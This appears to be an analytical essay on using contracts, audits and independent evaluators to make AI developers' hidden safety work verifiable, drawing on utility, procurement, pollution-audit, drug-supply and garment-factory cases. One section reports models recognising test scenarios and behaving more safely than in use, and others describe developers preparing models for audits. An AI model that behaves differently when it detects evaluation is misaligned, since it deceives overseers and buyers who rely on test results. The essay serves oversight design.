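The new rule reduced profits by making the contest closer. Suppose one contractor can do a job for €70,000 and a more careful one can do it for €80,000. If only price counts, the first wins by bidding just under €80,000 and earns about €10,000. If the second contractor's better index is worth €12,000 in the scoring, the second wins by bidding just under €82,000 and earns about €2,000. Acea pays slightly more and gets better work. The contractors had also paid for their improvements before the tender, so they could not insist on recovering that money in their bids.

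Andreyanov and colleagues value the reduction in blackouts, about 43 minutes per customer, at €6.6 million a year. (The paper gives this figure in hours, but its total is correct only for minutes.) They value the gain in safety at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year.

The safety estimate is much less reliable. It relies on a rule of thumb that 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses lead to one fatal accident, which implies that the audits prevented 0.54 to 0.82 fatal accidents a year. Yet a search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. The calculation also multiplies by the four workers on a typical site, as though each fatal accident killed all of them. If each accident killed one worker, the safety gain would be about €0.9 million to €1.3 million. The scheme still looks worthwhile, because the reduction in blackouts alone is worth three times the €2.2 million a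 year that the scheme would have cost Acea in the paper's worst case.

Acea used the new rule for only 35 tenders. Contractors objected strongly, and the company's lawyers disagreed about whether the rule was legal, because Italian and EU rules required the score to reflect the bid rather than the bidder. Acea dropped it in 2011 and went back to choosing on price, but inspectors could now suspend work if they found serious problems. Compliance stayed above 90% in most categories until the data end in 2017. This should not be attributed entirely to the scoring rule, since the power to suspend work and the equipment and habits contractors already had may explain it.

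Acea's contracts had always included penalties for poor work, but the company never enforced them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. Contractors failed three-quarters of the checks while they faced only those penalties.

### What carries over to AI

Acea had about 43 contracts a year for broadly similar work. In an earlier version of the paper, Andreyanov and colleagues say such a system suits only settings with many repeated tenders for similar contracts. A ministry that chooses a frontier model every three years would rate developers on models they have since replaced, and it would never have enough audits for a reliable index.

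Buyers make small purchasing decisions more often than large ones. A bank that uses models from several developers could adjust each developer's share of the work every quarter according to its record. A government could combine ratings from many agencies that renew their contracts at different times. The reward for a good record would be a larger share of the business, much as Toyota gives its best suppliers more orders.

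Acea's 136 items were also visible to anyone who visited the site. Nobody checked them in a form that could be scored until 2007, though Acea could have done so earlier. An auditor could similarly check some of an AI developer's safety work, such as whether it fixed known security flaws within a deadline, who had access to the model's weights, whether it reported incidents on time, and whether it finished the tests it had promised before releasing the model. The auditor would find it harder to check how much effort the testers put into drawing out a dangerous ability.

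An index built from the first kind of item would encourage developers to move staff away from the second. Acea could look at its blackouts to see whether unchecked work was getting worse. Serious AI accidents are too rare to be used this way, and no rule of thumb relates missed deadlines to catastrophes.

Although Acea was the largest buyer in its market, its contractors' complaints helped to end the scheme. A frontier developer with thousands of other customers could decline to bid.

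### Ratings that buyers inflate

US federal agencies have had to rate their contractors since the 1990s. Steven Kelman, who led procurement policy under President Clinton, had earlier observed that private companies used open tenders less than governments did, changed suppliers less often and were happier with what they bought. He wanted public buyers to consider suppliers' records too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors* describes the rules as they stood in 2015. Agencies had to rate contractors' quality, cost control, timeliness and management at least once a year on most contracts above $150,000. They also had to consider past performance when awarding negotiated contracts above a similar threshold, but each agency could decide how much weight to give it. A contractor with a bad record could lose future business, in addition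 to any fees, damages or termination under the current contract.

In practice, many ratings were missing or unhelpful. *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information* (Hawkins, 2014) cites a 2009 estimate by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, that only 31% of the contracts requiring a report had one. The GAO also found that officials often inflated ratings to avoid conflict with the contractor. Hawkins interviewed eight people who rated contractors for one military service. Four of the six who discussed motivation thought that ratings made contractors work harder. Four of seven doubted that ratings made the next purchase less risky, and one interviewee described the reports as "a lot of fluff".

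Hawkins concludes that officials rarely used the ratings to choose between bidders. A 2011 GAO report, quoted by Albano and colleagues, found that the bidder with the best marks on factors other than price won in almost all the purchases it examined. Both findings could be true, because those factors included experience and others besides past performance.

Inflated ratings weaken the incentive to work carefully, even when buyers give ratings heavy weight. Under Acea's formula, a contractor rated 40 percentage points above its rival could bid higher by about 13% of the reserve price and still win. If generous officials reduce that gap to three points, the advantage falls to 1%, and the contractor has little reason to spend money on careful work.

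Officials rate contractors generously partly because they fear disputes. Contractors may contest a rating, and since 2004 courts and appeal boards have begun to treat such complaints as legal claims. A federal court ruled in 2009 that it could not order an agency to change a rating, but officials still have to defend their ratings, often without detailed records. Acea's inspectors had an easier task because they only recorded whether a worker wore a helmet or a sign was in place, and they did not choose which contractor to visit.

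A federal official rating a frontier developer would have to judge work that is much harder to describe than a missing helmet. If the agency had built its systems around that developer's model, the official would also have to keep working with the company after giving it a bad rating.

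## Can inspections, audits and tests make safety effort visible enough to contract on?

A buyer that cannot judge a developer's safety work could pay an auditor to judge it, and make the developer's payment depend on the verdict. Even if a court cannot tell whether two weeks of testing were thorough, it can read the auditor's report and see whether the developer passed. But such a contract rewards the developer for passing the audit, which it may be able to do without doing the safety work.

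### An audit that a developer can prepare for

The developer in the earlier example could spend $20 million on safety work that its buyer cannot see. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing an audit if it does the work and a 50% chance if it does not. If the buyer pays a bonus, b, for passing, the work is worthwhile for the developer when 0.9b − $20 million is at least 0.5b. A bonus of $50 million is therefore enough, compared with the $2 billion needed when the bonus was for a clean record. Audit results are sometimes wrong, but under Holmstrom's informativeness principle even a noisy signal of effort can improve a contract.

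Suppose the developer can instead spend $5 million preparing for the audit, for example by training the model on questions like the auditor's or tidying its records. With this preparation, the developer passes 85% of the time.

| Developer's choice | Cost | Chance of passing | Expected profit with a $50 million bonus | Expected profit with a $300 million bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | $20 million | 90% | $25 million | $250 million |
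| Only prepares for the audit | $5 million | 85% | $37.5 million | $250 million |
| Does neither | $0 | 50% | $25 million | $150 million |

With a $50 million bonus, the developer prepares for the audit instead of doing the real safety work, and the buyer pays $42.5 million on average for a model that is no safer. The same happens with any bonus between about $14 million and $300 million. The real work costs $15 million more than preparation and raises the chance of passing by only five percentage points, so the developer earns more by doing it only if the bonus exceeds $300 million ($15 million / 0.05), which is more than the $200 million the whole contract is worth.

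The buyer can lower the bonus it needs to offer by making preparation less useful, for example by having the auditor come unannounced or write new tests each time. If a developer that prepared for the audit then passed only 60% of the time, $50 million would again be enough. If it passed 70% of the time, the bonus would have to be $75 million.

### How often to inspect

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) works out how a buyer should combine payment with random inspections. In the model, an agent decides how hard to work and, separately, whether to take costly safety measures. Neglecting them may cause a disaster. The buyer pays nothing if a disaster happens or an inspector finds neglect. An inspection always reveals whether the agent took the safety measures, but not how hard it worked.

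Let T be the expected payment to a careful agent, κ the cost of the safety measures, α the chance that neglect causes a disaster and β the chance of an inspection. A careless agent collects its pay only if it escapes both, so the agent takes the measures if

T − κ ≥ (1 − β)(1 − α)T

The table shows how often the buyer must inspect if the measures cost $20 million and neglect causes a disaster 1% of the time.

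| Payment the developer would lose | Chance of inspection needed |
|---|---|
| $25 million | 80% |
| $50 million | 39% |
| $100 million | 19% |
| $200 million | 9% |
| $2 billion | 0% |

The last row shows the $2 billion bonus again. In Fallah and Jordan's paper, the agent's pay is a share of what its work earns the buyer. They prove that when disasters are rare enough, even paying the agent all of those earnings will not keep it careful without inspections. In the example, inspections are necessary unless the model is worth at least $2 billion to the buyer.

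The more an inspection costs, the less the buyer should rely on it. Raising the payment from $25 million to $50 million saves the buyer about 0.4 inspections on average, so the increase is worthwhile only if an inspection costs more than about $62 million. If an inspection cost $80 million, the buyer should inspect about half the time and pay about $40 million. If it cost $2 million, the buyer should always inspect and pay no more than the $20 million that the work costs. But a buyer that is already paying $200 million for the model can also withhold that money if it finds neglect, so it needs to inspect only about one year in eleven.

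Fallah and Jordan prove that when inspections cost more, they become less frequent and the agent's pay rises. The agent's pay also rises when safety measures cost more, but inspections may become more or less frequent, because an agent with more to lose needs less checking.

A developer can therefore profit from being hard to inspect. Fallah and Jordan give an example in which a principal has a limited number of inspectors and agents who differ only in how much they cost to inspect. The principal may leave many of the agents with high inspection costs uninspected and pay them more instead. A frontier developer has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, but restrictions that make inspections slow and expensive also strengthen its bargaining position.

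*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies a buyer who first sees a cheap signal and can then pay for a second opinion. In one example, a company pays an AI service to write code but cannot tell which model the service used. The company can check for free whether the code compiles, or pay a programmer to review it. If the cheap signal is uninformative, the second opinion may cost as much as the buyer stands to gain. If safety work costs $20 million and is worth $40 million to the buyer, a $20 million inspection leaves the buyer with no net gain.

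Garbuz and colleagues also find that there may be no best contract when a buyer can inspect at random and promise a reward of any size. In the first audit example, the buyer could audit every time and pay $50 million for a pass, or audit 1% of the time and pay $5 billion. The developer's average reward is the same, but the second contract needs a hundredth of the audits, and a larger, rarer reward would be cheaper still. No developer should rely on a promise of that size. One remedy in the paper is to require that an inspected result never earn more than the same result without inspection, which stops the buyer from replacing frequent inspections with rare, very large rewards.

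More frequent inspections cannot make up for developers' ability to prepare for an audit, because the $300 million bonus already assumes an audit every time. If the buyer audited only half the time and paid the bonus unless the developer failed an audit, the bonus would have to be $600 million.

### The Gujarat trial

In Fallah and Jordan's model, the inspector always reports the truth, but a real inspector may have reasons not to. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to remove those reasons in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

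Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reported the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

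But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

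1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

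Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced such reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Ordinary auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system reduced that understatement by 50% to 70%.

Average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

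Some firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the way a firm was hired affected how honestly it reported.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Repeat readings do little if auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor on the side, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking the measurements. Evidence from outside the random comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

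### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to pass careless work. If such an auditor passed 80% of careless developers instead of 50%, the bonus in the first audit example would rise from $50 million to $200 million.

A powerful buyer could insist on choosing the auditor. But if the buyer owes a bonus when the developer passes, it saves money when the developer fails, so an auditor who depends on the buyer may be too harsh. A developer that expects to fail however carefully it works has no reason to spend the $20 million. The arrangement in Gujarat avoids both problems. A buyer and a developer could set up a similar one by agreeing on a list of auditors, drawing one at random and paying a fixed fee from a fund that neither controls. Several buyers could share the cost.

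Repeating an auditor's work is harder in AI. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same outlet ten days later and measure the same pollutants. A second AI evaluator could likewise rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same model, but it could not watch a red team that disbanded before the launch.

### Outside evaluators in late 2026

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. The company shared some internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by placing independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

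On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. CNBC notes that it remained unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and who they would report to. Because the accord is voluntary, a customer that wants an enforceable audit still has to write one into its own contract.

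Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-member team has company computers and office space and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and generally cannot see the design of the models.

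Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

At the second and third levels, an evaluator may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than the strict editorial control that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking as late as 5 October, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

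The negotiators also discussed having a developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would protect trade secrets. But staff may be less frank when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot easily tell whether its testing is unusually careless. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any limits on access.

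OpenAI had made less progress by October, when it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if employees fear for their jobs.

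### How independent the evaluators are

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks don't choose their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial.

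Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

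METR is in a stronger position. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. But an evaluator with its own funding still needs access, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions can decline to invite it back. METR could publicize such a refusal, which gives Anthropic a reason not to refuse.

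Neither arrangement appears to include anything like the repeat readings in Gujarat. METR's team also works separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, so those colleagues cannot review the team's evidence.

An outside assessor can learn a lot about a developer that may never reach its customers. A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help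 other developers go faster, which would increase the risks.

Access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain and called a factor above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A customer could not have discovered that difference by testing the model.

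A contract can depend on an auditor's conclusion even if the buyer never sees the evidence. METR's published assessment would be difficult to use this way, because it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A buyer that wants to tie payment to an audit needs to agree with the developer on a question the auditor can answer yes or no, such as whether the developer completed every test it had promised before release.

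### Models that recognise tests

Test results are evidence of how a model will behave in use only if it behaves much the same way in tests. A model that recognises a test may follow its rules more strictly than usual, and so look safer than it is.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing that a conversation was artificial in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* (Greek for "I think you are testing me"). If this happened at random, it would distort test results only slightly. A fault that appeared in 10% of ordinary conversations would still appear in 8.7% of tests, even if the model behaved perfectly whenever it noticed. But models may be more likely to notice unusual scenarios, which testers often need to bring out rare and dangerous behaviour.

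For a buyer, the effect resembles test preparation, though nobody at the developer has to intend it. Suppose that, in the first audit example, models recognise half of the audits and always pass those. A careless developer's chance of passing rises from 50% to 75%, and a careful one's from 90% to 95%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, so the necessary bonus doubles to $100 million.

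When a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of safety, yet a contract that rewards safety usually pays for passes. A failure is still informative, because a model that misbehaves despite recognising the test would probably misbehave in use as well. Testers can make scenarios more like ordinary use, as Anthropic recommended. Records of real conversations could be better evidence, but METR's team at Anthropic has no access to customer data.

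Tests can also mislead when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can change the result.

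### Auditing the model and auditing the developer

Testing a finished model is much easier than finding out how carefully its developer worked. A buyer can commission the tests itself, needs few of the developer's secrets and does not have to care how the developer achieved the result. But the tests reveal little about security or the decisions the developer made along the way, and a new model requires new tests.

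An auditor inside the company can examine the work itself. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. That could reveal much, though not all, of what customers cannot see.

| Safety work | What tests of the model can show | What an audit of the developer could add | What may stay hidden from both |
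|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Abilities that the auditor manages to draw out | Tests the developer ran and left out of its report | Abilities that more determined testers would have found |
| Red teaming | Whether the model resists the auditor's attacks | Hours spent; findings that nobody followed up | How hard the testers tried |
| Security | Almost nothing about the protection of the weights | Access records; how quickly staff fixed known flaws | Break-ins that nobody noticed; what staff do when nobody is watching |
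| Alignment research | How the model behaves in tests | Computing power the team received; whether its results changed the model | Problems that a more diligent team would have found |
| Holding a model back | Almost nothing | Warnings that managers overrode; what staff did with the time | Doubts that employees kept to themselves |

An auditor may be unable to prove in court what they saw, as the ministry's engineers were when they saw a red team stop early. One solution is to make the auditor's opinion final. Building contracts often let an architect certify that work is good enough to pay for, and a buyer and a developer could give an AI auditor the same authority. The developer would then have more reason to influence the auditor, so it would matter even more who chose and paid the auditor.

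A buyer could avoid relying on opinion by rewarding only what the auditor can count, such as hours of red teaming or the alignment team's computing power. The developer would then have a reason to log more hours without finding more faults, or to give the team computing power for work that has little to do with safety. Acea's auditors rarely faced this difficulty, because a worker who wears a helmet only for the inspection is still safer during it, whereas red teaming done only to log hours makes nobody safer.

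## What happened to hidden quality in other industries with a few large buyers?

US hospitals buy injectable drugs through a few large purchasing groups, and Western clothing brands buy from thousands of factories in Bangladesh. In both markets, the buyers are stronger than most suppliers but know little about how carefully those suppliers work. The drug market has mostly developed as the pessimistic view of buyer power predicts. In Bangladesh, the brands did little about unsafe buildings until a building full of their suppliers collapsed, after which they worked together to enforce safety.

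### Injectable drugs in the United States

Generic sterile injectables are off-patent drugs that hospitals give by needle or drip, such as morphine, saline and several cancer treatments. Americans spend about $15 billion a year on them (Wosińska and Frank, 2023, *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*). America's roughly 6,000 hospitals typically buy them through group purchasing organisations, which pool orders to negotiate lower prices.

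The available figures show that buyers are highly concentrated, but none is for injectables alone. *Drug Shortages* (2019), by a task force under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts the four largest purchasing groups' share of the medical supplies market at about 90%. Third Way's *What's Behind Drug Shortages and What to do About It* attributes about 90% of purchases of generic drugs, including pills, to three organisations.

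These injectables also have few sellers, and about 20% have only one generic manufacturer. A sole manufacturer should have some power over the price. But FDA found that, for each drug that later ran short, an average of three other companies had permission to sell it and were not doing so. Some contracts also let a purchasing group leave if a rival offers a lower price.

A sterile drug must be free of microbes and particles, but testing samples does not reliably show whether it is. Quality depends on daily decisions inside the factory about cleaning, maintenance, staff and how thoroughly to investigate a fault, and hospitals don't see these decisions. Often they cannot tell which factory made a drug, because the label may name only the company that ordered it, and the regulator removes product names from the inspection reports it publishes. So hospitals treat competing versions as identical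 and choose mainly by price.

Government inspectors do get inside the factories, but they check whether a manufacturer meets the minimum standard, not how far it exceeds it, and they announce almost all foreign inspections in advance. When they find a serious problem at a factory that makes much of an essential drug's supply, closing it may hurt patients more than leaving it open. Wosińska and Frank call such factories too important to fail. Managers who expect leniency for this reason have less incentive to prevent problems.

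Many manufacturers run ageing production lines around the clock and make as many as 20 or 30 products a year on one line, which raises the risk of contamination. They also have little backup capacity. Of about 900 approvals for generic injectables, only 11 (about 1%) listed a backup factory, compared with almost 20% of approvals for brand-name ones, according to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*, a summary of research by Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosińska. When a company finds mould or metal shavings in its product, it may have to shut a line or a whole plant, and its competitors can seldom replace the lost supply quickly.

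FDA economists studied 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. In 62% of cases, the shortage followed manufacturing or quality problems. Unexpected demand explained 12%, natural disasters 5% and discontinued products 3%, and the cause of the other 18% was unknown. Nearly two-thirds of the drugs were injectables, with a median price of $11.05 per injection in the year before the shortage.

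### Why hospitals do not pay for reliability

Hospitals bear little of the harm from a shortage. Wosińska and Frank put the extra labour cost of all shortages at about $66,000 a year for the average hospital, or 0.05% of its budget. An unpublished FDA analysis valued the deaths from a single 2011 shortage of a drug for septic shock at $13.7 billion, or more than $2 million per hospital. The labour cost may now be higher. *Testimony of Stephen Colvill* (2026) cites an estimate of $150,000 per hospital, which is still small by comparison.

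Medicare, the federal insurer that mainly covers older people, generally pays a hospital the same amount whichever manufacturer's version of a drug it chooses. A hospital that pays extra for a reliable supplier must therefore cover the extra cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to patients who won't know that a shortage was avoided.

The contracts make matters worse. They may penalize a manufacturer for failing to supply, but FDA describes these penalties as generally weak, and the manufacturer may lose little more than some revenue for a while. In the models of repeated dealing, the best buyer leaves a careless supplier and stays with a careful one, but a purchasing group with a low-price clause and a weak penalty for failure does nearly the reverse.

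A careful manufacturer also cannot count on large extra profits when a careless rival fails. Only 18% of the drugs in the FDA's sample had a price increase of at least 50% that began during the shortage and lasted six months. Production rose enough to replace half of the missing supply in only 42% of cases.

### How much did buyer power cause?

Woodcock and Wosińska, who both worked at the FDA, argued that the fundamental problem was the market's inability to observe and reward quality. The FDA later compared the shortage drugs with similar drugs that had not run short, and found a clear difference for 86 of the 163:

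| Before the shortage | The 86 drugs | Similar drugs with no shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in price | −2.5% | +2.9% |
| Yearly change in revenue | −12.9% | −3.3% |
| Drug's share of its company's revenue | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Share of company revenue from the factories that made it | 2.6% | 5.8% |

At these rates, revenue from one of the 86 drugs would halve in five years, which would give a company reason to put off replacing its equipment. But lower prices account for only a small part of the fall in revenue, and the quantity sold must also have been dropping by roughly 11% a year. Hard bargaining by a purchasing group could explain the lower prices, but the quantity sold may have fallen because doctors preferred newer drugs or because another manufacturer took the orders.

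The other 77 drugs showed no such decline, but the FDA seems to have divided the sample by these same trends, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Low revenue is therefore a plausible reason for about half of the shortages, but the comparison cannot prove that it caused them.

A change in Medicare's payments provides better evidence of cause. Yurukoglu and colleagues, whose 2017 study the FDA summarises, found that after Medicare cut what it paid for injectables, shortages increased most among drugs with many Medicare patients and large cuts. How much the reform affected a drug had little to do with the condition of any one factory, so the finding supports the claim that lower prices reduce investment in reliability. It does not show that the same cut would have done less harm if many small buyers had made it.

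Concentrated buying cannot fully explain the shortages of injectable drugs, because purchases of pills are also concentrated. In January 2023, 77 injectables were in shortage, roughly a fifth of the 300 to 400 on the market. They made up 62% of all drugs in shortage. Only 47 other drugs were in shortage, although more than 2,000 generic pills were on sale. Injectables are harder to make than pills and sell in much smaller quantities. Buyer power may do serious damage only where the product is also hard to make and the return on a new production line is low.

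Manufacturers also blame regulation. One industry group estimated that upgrading sterile equipment could take seven years from planning to the last approval, because each country reviews the change separately. FDA doubts that its own approvals are a major cause, since companies were not using 61% of the generic approvals they already held. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, but the unused approvals do suggest that lack of permission is often not the problem. An earlier government report suggested that manufacturers had contributed by adding products faster than capacity and running their factories too hard.

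A comparison of public shortage registers, *National and transnational drug shortages*, found that injectables made up a smaller share of shortages in European countries than in the United States. That could reflect the way American hospitals buy drugs, but the comparison did not cover prices or which drugs were generic.

The causes of shortages may also be changing. Twum (2026), in *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program*, attributes 42% of new shortages in 2022–2024 to quality problems or manufacturing delays and 32% to higher demand. The 2019 report used slightly different categories, so the drop from its figure of 62% is only a rough indication.

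There is strong evidence that factory problems set off many of the drug shortages, and reasonably good evidence that poor returns contribute to those problems. None of this evidence compares a drug sold to a few strong buyers with the same drug sold to many weak ones.

### Attempts to rate the factories

When hospitals cannot see quality, experts could rate it for them. The 2019 task force recommended rating factories on "quality management maturity", meaning how far their practices go beyond the legal minimum. In early pilots, assessors examined seven US factories and eight foreign producers of active ingredients. Maguire, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs* that the assessments cover a factory's culture and practices, not the quality of its drugs.

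A newer version in 2024 covered nine factories. Teams of three assessors spent five days on each and scored it from 1 to 5 in five areas, including management's commitment to quality and readiness for disruptions. The weakest factory's scores ranged from 2.2 to 2.7, and those of the factory with the highest average ranged from 4.4 to 4.9. All nine had volunteered, and only companies with a clean inspection record could take part, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*. Factories that pass official inspections can evidently still differ widely, and outsiders can measure some of the differences.

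The measurements are still rough. Assessors' scores sometimes differed, and the FDA has been simplifying the questions. Nobody has yet shown that factories with high scores in these trials later cause fewer shortages. The factories also had little reason to exaggerate, since their scores brought them no sales. In the first pilots, they received preparatory materials at least two weeks ahead. This is harmless when the purpose is advice, but it would be a weakness if hospitals paid more for a high score.

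Hospitals cannot use the results because the published scores identify factories only by letter. The programme remains voluntary. FDA's *CDER Quality Management Maturity* invited up to nine more factories to join a third round in 2026, seven years after the task force's recommendation.

Publishing the names would probably not be enough. Colvill says few manufacturers of generic injectables have taken part in this programme or in two similar ones outside government. Wosińska (2025) says hospitals already have some tools for choosing reliable suppliers but usually lack a financial reason to use them.

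Colvill proposes that Medicare pay hospitals a bonus for buying drugs whose supply chains an approved programme has evaluated, or for committing to a supplier in advance. A 20% bonus on every generic injectable would cost up to $3 billion a year. Colvill co-founded an organisation that rates drug suppliers, so he is not neutral about ratings. However, under his proposal Medicare would at first pay only for a drug's supply chain having been evaluated, and would reward high scores once the ratings had proved accurate.

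Some hospitals have already gone further on their own through Civica, a nonprofit supplier that hospital systems helped set up. The hospitals commit to buy and Civica commits to deliver. Colvill reports some success but says that such contracts cover only a small share of generic drugs. Hospitals that are short of money still have a reason to take the cheapest current offer.

### Clothing factories in Bangladesh before 2013

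Bangladesh has thousands of clothing factories, most of which compete for orders from foreign brands and retailers. A brand can usually move its orders to another factory, but a factory that loses its main customer may have to close. Brands used that advantage to get low prices and fast delivery, even though no single brand dominates the industry.

They also had codes of conduct and hired auditors to check compliance. These social audits covered things like wages, working hours, child labour and fire exits. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka housing five clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Its owner had added upper floors illegally. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories, but it was not their job to judge whether the building was sound.

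Cracks had appeared in the building the day before the disaster. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. A factory that shipped late could have to give the buyer a discount or could lose the next order, so pressure from buyers may well have contributed, though the recklessness of the owner and managers would be enough to explain the disaster.

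The danger of collapse was not especially hard to detect, unlike careless cleaning in a drug factory, because a structural engineer could have found it in an afternoon. The brands had the power to demand an inspection but did not use it, partly because collapsing buildings killed the factories' workers rather than the brands' customers.

### The Accord

Within weeks of the collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined the Accord, which covered over 1,600 factories with about two million workers.

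Engineers working for the Accord, not for one brand or factory, inspected the buildings and published what they found. The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every signatory, so it could not switch to a less demanding one. The brands also had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, through loans, better prices or other help.

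Most unusually, the promise bound the buyers. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it failed to enforce the rules on its suppliers. They did so twice, and both cases ended in settlements, one for more than $2 million. Making the promise binding dealt with the hold-up problem, in which a strong buyer has an incentive to break its promise once the supplier has spent the money.

Factories had fixed around 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections by the end of the decade, according to the Accord. Most of the fixes were things an engineer could check on a later visit, such as fire doors, sprinklers and reinforced columns. But the inspections had not covered boilers when one exploded in 2017 at a factory under the Accord, killing more than ten people.

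The brands do not seem to have paid much more for clothes made in safer factories. In *Binding Power* (2018), the labour researcher Mark Anner estimated that the prices they paid suppliers had fallen by about 13% since the collapse, and that delivery times had shortened. A brand could keep its promise on building safety and still recover the cost in the next price negotiation. Factories went ahead with the repairs because exclusion would have cost them much more than the work.

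Some suppliers do get better prices. Cajal-Grossi, Macchiavello and Noguera (2023) found that Bangladeshi factories earned higher margins on orders from buyers that kept returning to the same suppliers than on similar orders from buyers that shopped around. These higher margins resemble the premium in the models of repeated dealing, but the study did not measure safety.

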